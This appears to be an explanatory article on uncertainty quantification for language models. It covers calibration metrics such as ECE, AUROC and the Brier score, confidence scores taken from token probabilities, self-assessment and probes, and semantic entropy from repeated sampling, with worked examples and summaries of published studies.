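# Uncertainty quantification in foundation models: flagging unreliable answers, and the limits for agents

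## What a confidence score is and how to tell whether it is any good

Uncertainty quantification is the practice of estimating how likely a prediction is to be wrong. Foundation models are large neural networks that developers train on broad collections of text, images or sound and then put to many uses. For these models, uncertainty quantification usually means giving each answer a confidence score, which is higher when the answer is more likely to be right. (Many papers instead report an uncertainty score, which is higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong.) A person or a program can then flag answers with low confidence scores as too doubtful to use without a further step. Most of the research concerns language models, the foundation models that produce text and run chatbots such as ChatGPT.

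Confidence scores are useful because wrong answers from these models tend to look exactly like right ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, without marking any of them as a guess. His birthday is in autumn. They argue that developers reward guessing when they tune models to do well on tests, because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". Newer chatbots are better but still uneven. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded the replies to 22 of the questions. Many replies were accurate, but some presented outdated information as current.

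Whoever receives such an answer has to use it, check it or withhold it. A person who uses every answer will use some wrong ones, and checking them all takes as long as working without the model.

### The probability of a wording and the probability of a claim

The obvious place to look for a score is the model's own arithmetic. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, either the most probable or a random one in proportion to the probabilities, and adds it to the text. Then the network repeats the calculation on the longer text. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer:

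p(answer | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, describe this product as the equivalent, for generated text, of an ordinary classifier's confidence score. A drawback is that it shrinks as the answer gets longer, even when each token is just as probable. Three tokens at 0.9 each give 0.73, and ten give 0.35.

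Length is fairly easy to correct for, but *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) raises a more basic objection. It argues that the product is the probability of a wording and should not be read as the probability that the claim is true. The same claim can be worded in many ways, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", as Lin, Lan and colleagues note in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026). If a model gave those three strings probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, none would score above 0.5 even though every possible reply was right. Text is also a skewed record of the world. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention a banana's colour when it is yellow.

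Training a model to answer questions can also push its token probabilities above the chance that its answers are right. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the best prediction for every toss is heads, so a well-trained model should give the word "heads" a probability near 1, even though the prediction has a 0.6 chance of coming true. Similarly, if a model has only partly learned a birth date, it will be right most often by always giving its single best guess. Researchers often find that token probabilities are higher than the rate of right answers and call this overconfidence. Wagner and Abend consider this a category error, because the two quantities were never supposed to match.

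This seems right as an argument against taking the score at face value, but the score may still be useful. It can be wrong as a probability and still be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so each of these properties needs its own test.

### Ten answers, scored

A score has good calibration if it matches how often the answers are right, so that 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. It has good discrimination if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, whatever its absolute values. Suppose a model answers ten questions as follows.

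| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | .95 | .90 | .90 | .85 | .80 | .70 | .65 | .60 | .50 | .30 |
| Outcome | right | right | right | **wrong** | right | right | right | **wrong** | **wrong** | **wrong** |

Accuracy is 60% and mean confidence is 71.5%, so on the whole the scores are 11.5 points too high.

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. With groups 0.2 wide, the five answers from .80 upwards have a mean confidence of .88 and an accuracy of .80, a gap of .08. The three from .60 to .70 have a mean of .65 and an accuracy of .67. The last two answers are each alone in a group and wrong, so their gaps equal their confidence scores, .50 and .30. The weighted average is 0.125. This result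 depends on the grouping. A single group for all ten answers gives 0.115, and a separate group for each distinct score gives 0.335. Lin and colleagues warn that the choice of grouping can change which method scores best in a comparison.

**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Three of the wrong answers (8, 9 and 10) score below every right answer, which puts 18 pairs in the correct order. Answer 4, the confident mistake, scores below three right answers and above the other three, which adds 3 correctly ordered pairs. The AUROC is therefore 21/24, or 0.875. It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all ten leaves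 it at 0.875, while mean confidence drops to about 36%.

**The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and these ten answers score 0.170. Answer 4 contributes more than two fifths of that because squaring gives confident mistakes a large penalty. The Brier score combines both properties, since it equals the calibration error (in squared form), minus a term that grows as the confidence score better separates likely successes from likely failures, plus a term that depends only on the model's overall accuracy.

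When someone uses the score to decide which questions the model answers, **coverage** is the share it answers, and **selective error** is the error rate among those answers.

| Answer only at or above | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|
| no threshold | 100% | 40% |
| .65 | 70% | 14% |
| .80 | 50% | 20% |
| .90 | 30% | 0% |

Answering only when the score is .80 or above cuts the error rate from 40% to 20%, but withholds two right answers along with three wrong ones. A threshold of .65 gives a lower error rate and withholds fewer right answers. That is a chance result of having only ten answers, and real thresholds should be set on a much larger labelled sample.

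### Calibrated and useless

Replacing all ten scores with .60, the model's average accuracy, lowers the ECE to zero. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) explains that every answer then falls in the same group, where mean confidence equals accuracy. But every pair of answers ties, so the AUROC is 0.5, and any threshold flags either all ten answers or none. Judged by ECE alone, these uninformative scores are better than the useful ones they replaced. The Brier score, however, worsens from 0.170 to 0.240.

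Matta and colleagues also point out that a score is calibrated only with respect to a particular set of questions. Suppose the first five questions were about geography and the last five about chemistry. A constant score of .60 would then be 20 points too low for geography and 20 points too high for chemistry, but these errors cancel out in the overall figure.

Real scores behave much like this. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) compared several scores on 10,705 answers from gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model. Nearly all the questions came with a passage containing the answer, and the model got 81% right. In the table, stated confidence is a probability the model writes when asked, and a probe is a small classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activations whether an answer is correct. The last column shows the coverage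 when accepted answers must be 95% accurate.

| Score | ECE | AUROC | Coverage at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, every time | 0.00 | 0.50 | none |
| Stated confidence | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.0% |
| Token probabilities, averaged over the answer | 0.11 | 0.80 | 15.4% |
| Probe | 0.22 | 0.88 | 62.1% |

The table's rows run from best to worst by ECE, but from worst to best by either of the other columns. The stated confidences look reasonably well calibrated because they cluster near the average accuracy, and they took only eight distinct values across all the answers. The token-probability row also bears on the earlier argument, because it shows that a score can rank answers fairly well even if it shouldn't be read as the chance of being right. However, the token probabilities have to come from the right words. When Alves and Vermeersch averaged over the whole output, including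 formatting and explanation, the AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.64.

Poor calibration is less serious than poor ranking because it is easy to repair with labelled examples. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from old scores to new ones, reduced the probe's ECE from 0.22 to 0.006 without changing its AUROC. This kind of rescaling cannot repair a bad ranking because it keeps the scores in the same order. The particular numbers warrant some caution, since a model this small may be unusually poor at judging itself, and the probe's AUROC was only 0.62 on the 164 questions that came without a passage.

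Even a confidence score with an AUROC at the top of the usual range may have to discard many right answers to reach a very low error rate. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed published results and found AUROCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 for factual questions. They then simulated a well-calibrated score with an AUROC of 0.71 on a model that is wrong 25% of the time. Reducing the error rate to 5% required discarding 52% of the right answers. The loss was still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and it fell below 5% only from about 0.95.

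Comparisons between models need extra care because calibration measures also depend on accuracy. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, with 82.7% right, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103. (Both have since been superseded.) *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about concluding that Claude Opus 4.6 has the better sense of its own limits. Two models could assign confidence in the same way, averaging .80 on right answers and .60 on wrong ones, but differ in accuracy. If the first is right 75% of the time, its mean confidence is also 75%. If the second is right 50% of the time, its mean confidence is 70%, and it looks badly overconfident. AUROC would be the same for both, because it compares right answers with wrong ones regardless of how many there are of each.

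### Ambiguity and ignorance

A low score marks an answer as doubtful but doesn't show why. The cause may be ambiguity (aleatoric uncertainty), meaning that the question has several valid readings or answers, or ignorance (epistemic uncertainty), meaning that the model lacks knowledge. Liu and colleagues give the example "What is the capital of this country?", which is ambiguous, so no amount of extra training would settle it. The question about Adam Kalai's birthday is clear, but the model lacked the fact.

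Lin and colleagues write that a system should ask the user what they meant when a question is ambiguous, and look the fact up or pass the question to someone else when the model doesn't know the answer. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) describes a model that knows the answer but still varies its replies, because the question has several correct answers or the answer has several correct phrasings. Those replies need no action, since flagging them would withhold good answers.

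In theory the two kinds of doubt separate cleanly. Imagine many models that all fit the same training data. Measure doubt by entropy, which is 0 bits when one answer is certain and 1 bit when two answers are equally likely. Then

total entropy = average entropy within each model + disagreement between the models

The first term is ambiguity and the second is ignorance. If two models both split their probability evenly between answers X and Y, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it ambiguity. If one model is certain of X and the other is certain of Y, their average is still an even split and the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is ignorance.

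A deployed system is one model, so there is no other model to compare it with. The second term is therefore always zero, and the formula counts missing knowledge as ambiguity. Researchers instead use substitutes, such as writing several clarified versions of a question and comparing the answers. Different answers suggest that the question is ambiguous, since each version fixes one reading.

All of this concerns a model that answers once. An agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools, such as a search engine or a database, and reading what they return. A step is one action, and a run is one complete attempt at the task. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a flight-booking agent that asks for the customer's ID, queries a database and eventually makes a reservation. The paper treats a single answer as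 a run with one step.

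## Getting a score from a single answer

The confidence scores that take the least compute need only one answer from the model. They come from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens in its answer, from its assessment of that answer, or from the activations inside the network. The choice depends largely on access. Anyone who runs an open model can read all three, but companies that sell closed models often withhold the token probabilities, as *ConfidenceBench* notes, and may return only text.

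### Token probabilities

The simplest score is the product of the token probabilities, called the sequence probability. To correct for length, researchers often use a length-normalised version. For an answer of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

length-normalised probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

The length-normalised probability is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Many papers report its inverse, perplexity, as an uncertainty score.

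Suppose a model wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia but correctly names the author of *Middlemarch*. For simplicity, each word is one token.

| Answer | Token probabilities | Sequence probability | Length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" (wrong) | .65 | .65 | .65 |
| "The author is George Eliot" (right) | .80, .90, .95, .90, .98 | .60 | .90 |
| "The capital of Australia is Sydney" (wrong) | .80, .98, .99, .99, .99, .65 | .49 | .89 |

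The right answer has a lower sequence probability than the one-word wrong answer only because it is longer. Length normalisation corrects this. But if the prompt asks for a full sentence, as in the last row, the wrong answer's normalised score rises to .89, almost as high as the right answer's, because five easily predicted words are averaged with the doubtful one.

Neither score depends on what else the model might have written. Entropy does. At each position it is

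H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. If "Sydney" has a probability of .65 and "Canberra" has the other .35, the entropy is 0.93 bits. If 35 different names share the other .35 equally, it is 2.73 bits. The score for the answer is the mean or the maximum over its positions. As Xia, Xu and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025), entropy requires the whole probability distribution at each position, whereas the other two scores need only the probabilities of the chosen tokens.

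All of these scores take almost no extra computation, because the model computes the probabilities anyway. Researchers have long known that the scores are unreliable as probabilities of being right. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, asked whether three early models were well calibrated on question answering and answered with "a relatively emphatic no".

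The probabilities also depend on the text before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions. The prompt asked each model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was right. Under that prompt, the length-normalised probabilities had a mean AUROC of 0.757. Scoring the same answers after the bare question lowered the AUROC to 0.568 and the average score from 0.73 to 0.15. The models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, so which method looked better depended on the prompt. Most of the shift came from the instruction, even when it asked only for a short guess. It therefore seems safest to save the probabilities as the model writes the answer, rather than compute them later under another prompt.

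For short factual answers, the first token may be enough to estimate reliability. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tested a score based on the first token of the answer, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of trivia questions. The score's mean AUROC was 0.820, against 0.700 for stated confidence and 0.793 for a method that compared the meanings of ten extra answers. The advantage was smaller on the set with longer and more varied answers. The method presumably needs replies that begin with the answer, since the probability of an opening "The" is little indication of whether the answer is correct.

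### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Another approach is to have the model evaluate its own answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced a score called P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. After the model answers a question, it receives a second prompt containing the question, the proposed answer, and two options for whether that answer is (A) true or (B) false. The score is the probability the model gives to "(A)". This avoids the problem of many possible wordings, because there are only two replies. It requires a second call that produces one token, and access to that token's probability.

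Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested P(True) on trivia, arithmetic, text completion, mathematical word problems and code. Answers from their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, were far more likely to be right when P(True) was above 0.5. But without worked examples in the prompt, the scores stayed close to 0.5 and were poorly calibrated. Adding twenty examples improved calibration more than the ranking of answers. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, though less for mathematics and code.

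A weakness of the method is that the model judging the answer has the same gaps as the model that wrote it. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could judge the answers of smaller models more easily than their own.

More recent results are mixed. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared P(True) with average token log-probability on science questions. With P(True), the Brier score improved from 0.269 to about 0.21 for the small model Phi-2, and from 0.427 to 0.36–0.37 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B. The latter is still worse than the 0.25 that results from giving every answer a score of 50%. On 2,000 questions about tables, *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) found an AUROC of only 0.57 for P(True) with Llama-3.3-70B. Stated confidence scored 0.52, and methods that compare several answers reached about 0.75.

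### Stated confidence

Stated confidence works with any model that can write a number. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), for example, the model is prompted for an integer from 0 to 100, with 70 defined as moderately confident. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) describes two alternatives. The model can list two candidate answers with a probability for each, or divide a total probability of 1 among several candidates, including "None of the above". The second format is used because a model prompted for a single number may consider only its preferred answer.

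Models asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 mostly give the same few numbers. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often and was right on 85% of those questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. Even if a system accepted only the answers Gemini rated 100, the strictest possible threshold, about 21% of them would be wrong.

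The less common, lower numbers still tended to accompany wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-5.2 and 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Some newer models still bunch their confidence scores. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of about 98 but was right about 82% of the time. When the test buried the evidence among other material, the model still gave 118 of its 123 answers a confidence of 90 or more. Claude Fable 5 spread its scores more widely. It was close to calibrated in the clean version of the test and mildly overconfident in the buried one. The error rates depended on how the graders treated disputed answers, but confident mistakes were common under every scoring method.

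*ConfidenceBench* also found large differences between models. It tested 15 models on 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time would give a Brier score of 0.1875, and five models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 because it stated high confidence in many wrong answers. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105, almost level with the best models.

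Some changes to the wording of the request matter much more than others. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for a confidence from 0 to 1 in two slightly different ways, and the two sets of numbers correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. Changing the scale had a consistent effect in Dai and Wang's tests. They measured how much of the information available to a model about its own correctness ended up in its stated confidence, with 1 as the ideal. Replacing the 0–100 scale with 0–20 raised this from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Starting the scale at 60 did not help, because the models still gave numbers near the top. Explaining what the numbers mean may help more. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used revised prompts with a rubric that reserved 95–100 for absolute certainty, and calibration improved on every GPT, Claude and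 Gemini model it tested.

A model's stated confidence sometimes has little to do with the particular answer, and a better prompt may not fix that. Kim and Kang gave models either a correct answer or another model's plausible mistake and asked how likely it was to be right. The stated confidence barely distinguished the two. Their main tests used models with up to 9 billion parameters, so the largest models may well do better.

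### Predicting success from the question alone

A model can also produce a score before it answers, which lets a system skip a difficult question instead of trying it and failing. Kadavath and colleagues called their version P(IK), the probability that "I know".

To make the training labels, they had the model answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the training data contained 20 copies labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They added an output to the network that turns the activations at the last token of the question into a probability, and trained it together with the rest of the model. The table gives the resulting AUROCs for the 52-billion-parameter model, where a question counts as known if the model got it right in more than half of its attempts.

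| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, text completion and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Text completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Code | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The first column shows that P(IK) partly carried over to new kinds of question. The second shows how much it helped to train on the kind of question being tested, although word problems also improved without being in the training data. Calibration carried over less well. After training on trivia alone, the model gave low scores to nearly all the text-completion questions, including those it could answer.

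P(IK) changed with the information in the prompt. The model estimated an 18% chance that it could name the state whose rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013. When the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, the estimate rose to 78%.

P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models trained on different data, using questions that only one of them answered correctly. The first model's average P(IK) was .463 on the questions it alone got right and .408 on those only the other got right. The second model's corresponding averages were .477 and .409. These small gaps suggest some self-knowledge, but general difficulty probably accounts for most of the score.

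Current models can make such predictions about much harder problems without special training. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to select 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to estimate its chance on each. After an audit removed 13, the model attempted the other 87. Its estimates had an AUROC of 0.714, which is respectable given that the model had already left out the problems it thought it would probably fail.

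### Probes

A probe takes less compute to train than P(IK) because it leaves the model unchanged. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, built probes for three small open models. They sampled 32 answers to each of 20,000 training questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA, and marked an answer right if its text closely matched the reference. For each distinct answer they recorded the activations at a given layer, which in gemma-2-2b-it are a list of 2,304 numbers. They then trained a small neural network to predict from those numbers whether the answer had been marked right. They trained one probe per layer and kept the one that did best on separate trivia questions, usually one for a layer near the middle of the network. A trained probe adds very little compute per answer, but using it requires access to the activations,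 and training it requires labelled answers.

A probe's failures typically come when the questions differ from those it was trained on. It may have learned a shortcut, such as the length or style of right answers in its training data, that doesn't work elsewhere. Bhandari and colleagues tried to block these shortcuts by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to predict whether that word was correct. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so the style of an answer alone could not reveal the label. They trained both kinds of probe only on TriviaQA and tested them on HaluEval and on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things.

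| Model | Training labels | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | right or wrong | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-2-2b | added True or False | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | right or wrong | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | added True or False | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | right or wrong | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | added True or False | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

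The added word improved AUROC in five of the six tests on new questions. But the two designs also read activations at different positions, so the labels may not explain the whole gain. Even the better probes reached an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.74 on new questions, so relying on them would leave many mistakes unflagged or withhold many right answers.

Other studies disagree about how badly probes transfer. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that both elaborate detectors and simple probes performed near randomly outside the training data. *ICR Probe* (2025), which also uses changes in the activations and the network's attention scores, kept an AUROC of at least 0.66 on new datasets. None of these results justifies using a probe on a new kind of question without testing it first.

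Probes also miss some errors on familiar material. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found that a probe missed errors more often on problems beyond the model's ability than on problems the model came close to solving. Asking the model to try again is also least likely to help with the problems beyond its ability.

Probes can still help check text from closed models. *Grounding Probes* (2026) feeds the closed model's text into a separate open model and applies the probe to the open model's activations. This can help detect statements that a source passage doesn't support, but it cannot directly measure what the closed model knows. Changing the open model also requires training a new probe.

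### Comparing the scores

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tested 16 methods on models that answered without writing out any reasoning. Among the scores that need only one answer, sequence probability had the best overall rank, ahead of P(True) and stated confidence. Scores based on repeated answers did better still. The AUROCs below are for trivia questions and for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks.

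| Task and model | Sequence probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Trivia, Qwen3-4B | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Trivia, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Trivia, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Code, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Code, Qwen3-4B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
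| Code, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.41 |

The differences between models are as large as those between methods. P(True) is the best score for Qwen3-4B on trivia but no better than guessing for Llama-3.2-3B. On code, both kinds of self-assessment beat token probabilities for the Qwen models. For the Llama model, both self-assessment results fall below 0.5, so wrong answers tended to get higher scores than right ones. With so few programming tasks, gaps of a few points could be due to chance.

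In tests of Llama-3.1-8B, Xia and colleagues also found that how well a score worked depended on the task. Stated confidence was among the weakest scores on TriviaQA, but both it and P(True) were among the best on SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions. Perplexity performed about as well as guessing on two multiple-choice sets.

Ou and colleagues did not include probes in this comparison. Alves and Vermeersch found that a probe beat both token probabilities and stated confidence, but the probe was trained on labelled data similar to the test questions. These comparisons also used mostly small open models, so they probably underestimate how well stated confidence works for the strongest closed models, given that Dai and Wang measured 0.88 for GPT-5.2.

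For a closed model that returns only text, the natural starting point is to ask the model to state its confidence, preferably on a coarse scale with a rubric. If many answers share the top number, no threshold will separate them, and the system will need repeated answers or an outside check. Token probabilities are also worth recording if the provider supplies them.

With an open model, token probabilities are a good default because they need no training. A probe is worth building if there are enough labelled answers to the kinds of question the system will receive, and if someone will retest it when those questions change.

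Token probabilities are again a strong choice on a tight budget, especially when the answers are short and the score covers only the words that state the answer. Stated confidence adds a few tokens to each reply, and P(True) adds a second call. A probe takes little compute to run, but labelling the answers to train it may cost more than all the other methods combined.

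## Getting a score by asking the same question several times

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. No single reply looked doubtful, but the disagreement between them showed that the model was guessing. A consistency score measures how much a model's answers agree when the system asks the same question several times, sampling tokens at random. This requires no labelled examples, and the simplest versions need only the text of the answers, so they also work with closed models.

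Disagreement signals doubt because a model that has learned a fact gives it most of the probability, so repeated samples usually return the same fact. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) gives the example of "Lionel Messi is a", where "footballer" probably gets a high probability. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, and the one the model picks will probably be wrong. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) calls such wrong and arbitrary answers confabulations. For instance, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

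### Semantic entropy

Answers can differ in wording but agree in meaning, so a program that compares their exact text will overestimate the model's uncertainty. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy to solve this. It measures the spread of the answers over distinct meanings, in four steps.

The model answers the same question, say, ten times. A setting called temperature controls how random the answers are. Kuhn and colleagues got the best results at 0.5, because lower temperatures gave answers that were too alike and higher ones gave less accurate answers. Farquhar and colleagues used 1 and found that the details of sampling made little difference. They also took one answer at 0.1, which is close to the model's best guess, and used the score to judge that answer.

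Two answers count as having the same meaning if each entails the other, which means that whenever one is true, the other must be too. The program attaches the question to both answers before comparing them, because "Paris" on its own doesn't state anything. Either a small model trained to judge entailment or a general chatbot can make the comparison. Kuhn and colleagues checked a small model's judgments by hand on 300 answers from each of two datasets, and it was right about 93% and 95% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 61% at a temperature of 1.5, where many answers were nonsense.

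To group the answers, the program takes them one at a time and compares each with the first member of every existing group. If the two entail each other, the answer joins that group; an answer that matches no group starts a new one.

**Compute the entropy.** With p(c) as the share of the answers in group c,

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Suppose the question is the capital of Australia, and six answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. Then

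−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms, and equals 1.44 bits. If all ten answers mean Canberra, there is one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0. Ten different meanings would give the maximum, 2.30. Higher scores indicate more uncertainty, so answers with high scores are the ones to flag. If no two of the ten answers had the same wording, entropy computed over wordings instead of meanings would be 2.30 in all of these cases.

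The version above, which counts answers, is called discrete semantic entropy. The original version adds up the probabilities the model gave to the answers in each group. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, "Paris" has a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 over the three wordings but 0.33 over the two meanings.

*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) also points out a statistical error in the 2023 paper. The 2023 formula averaged −ln p(c) equally over the groups, so a rare meaning counted as much as a common one. For the Canberra example, that would give 1.34 instead of 0.90. Farquhar and colleagues weighted each group by its probability, as the definition requires. They also found that the discrete version worked about as well, so it is a sensible default when token probabilities are missing.

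Mutual entailment can be too strict. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the program put them in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain. The score also rises when a question has several right answers. Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, consider this kind of ambiguity the main source of uncertainty on TriviaQA.

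### How well it finds wrong answers

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters, on 8,000 questions from TriviaQA and about 8,000 from CoQA, where the model answers from a passage. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. A length-normalised entropy over wordings, computed from the same samples, reached 0.80 and 0.75, so grouping by meaning helped slightly. On TriviaQA, counting the distinct meanings gave 0.79. Ten answers there fell into 1.9 groups on average when the model was right and 3.9 when it was wrong.

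The advantage was larger with full-sentence answers, which leave more room for rewording. Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and primary-school mathematics, with 400 test questions from each. They withheld any accompanying passages to make the questions harder. Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.687 for a probe trained on right and wrong answers. P(True) scored lower than semantic entropy even though its prompt included the sampled answers and worked examples. Semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size.

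Tests on newer models gave similar results. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.88 on TriviaQA for four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. But in the first-token study described earlier, a score from the first token of one short answer slightly outperformed comparing the meanings of ten sampled answers. Repeated sampling seems most worthwhile when answers are a sentence or longer.

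Many variants have followed. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) points out that most of them combine a way to compare pairs of answers with a way to turn the comparisons into one number. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) changes the first part. It converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and groups answers by distance, which avoids the entailment tests. For computer code, *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) groups programs that behave the same way, even if they are written differently. Other methods change the second part and compute a score directly from the degrees of similarity, without grouping the answers.

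Any such score depends on the judge that compares the answers. *Meaning-Dependent Judge Sensitivity Changes the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026) proves that when a judge detects some meanings more reliably than others, this changes how accurately anyone can estimate the entropy from a given number of samples. A judge is therefore worth checking by hand on the kind of answer the system will produce, as Kuhn and colleagues did.

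### Long answers

A biography or a report contains many claims, so two versions of it will rarely have the same overall meaning. SelfCheckGPT, a method by Manakul and colleagues, therefore scores each sentence separately. The model writes the passage once, then writes 20 more versions from the same prompt, and the program checks each sentence of the original against all 20. In the best variant, another language model reads one version at a time and outputs whether it supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1, and anything else as 0.5, and the average is the sentence's uncertainty score. If the output is "yes" for 14 versions and "no" for six, the sentence scores 0.3.

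The four other variants replace that question with a method that needs less compute or is more mechanical. One uses an entailment model to estimate how strongly each version contradicts the sentence. Another finds the word in the sentence that is rarest across all the versions. A third measures how similar the sentence is to the closest sentence in each version. The fourth generates multiple-choice questions about the sentence and checks whether the other versions lead to the same answers.

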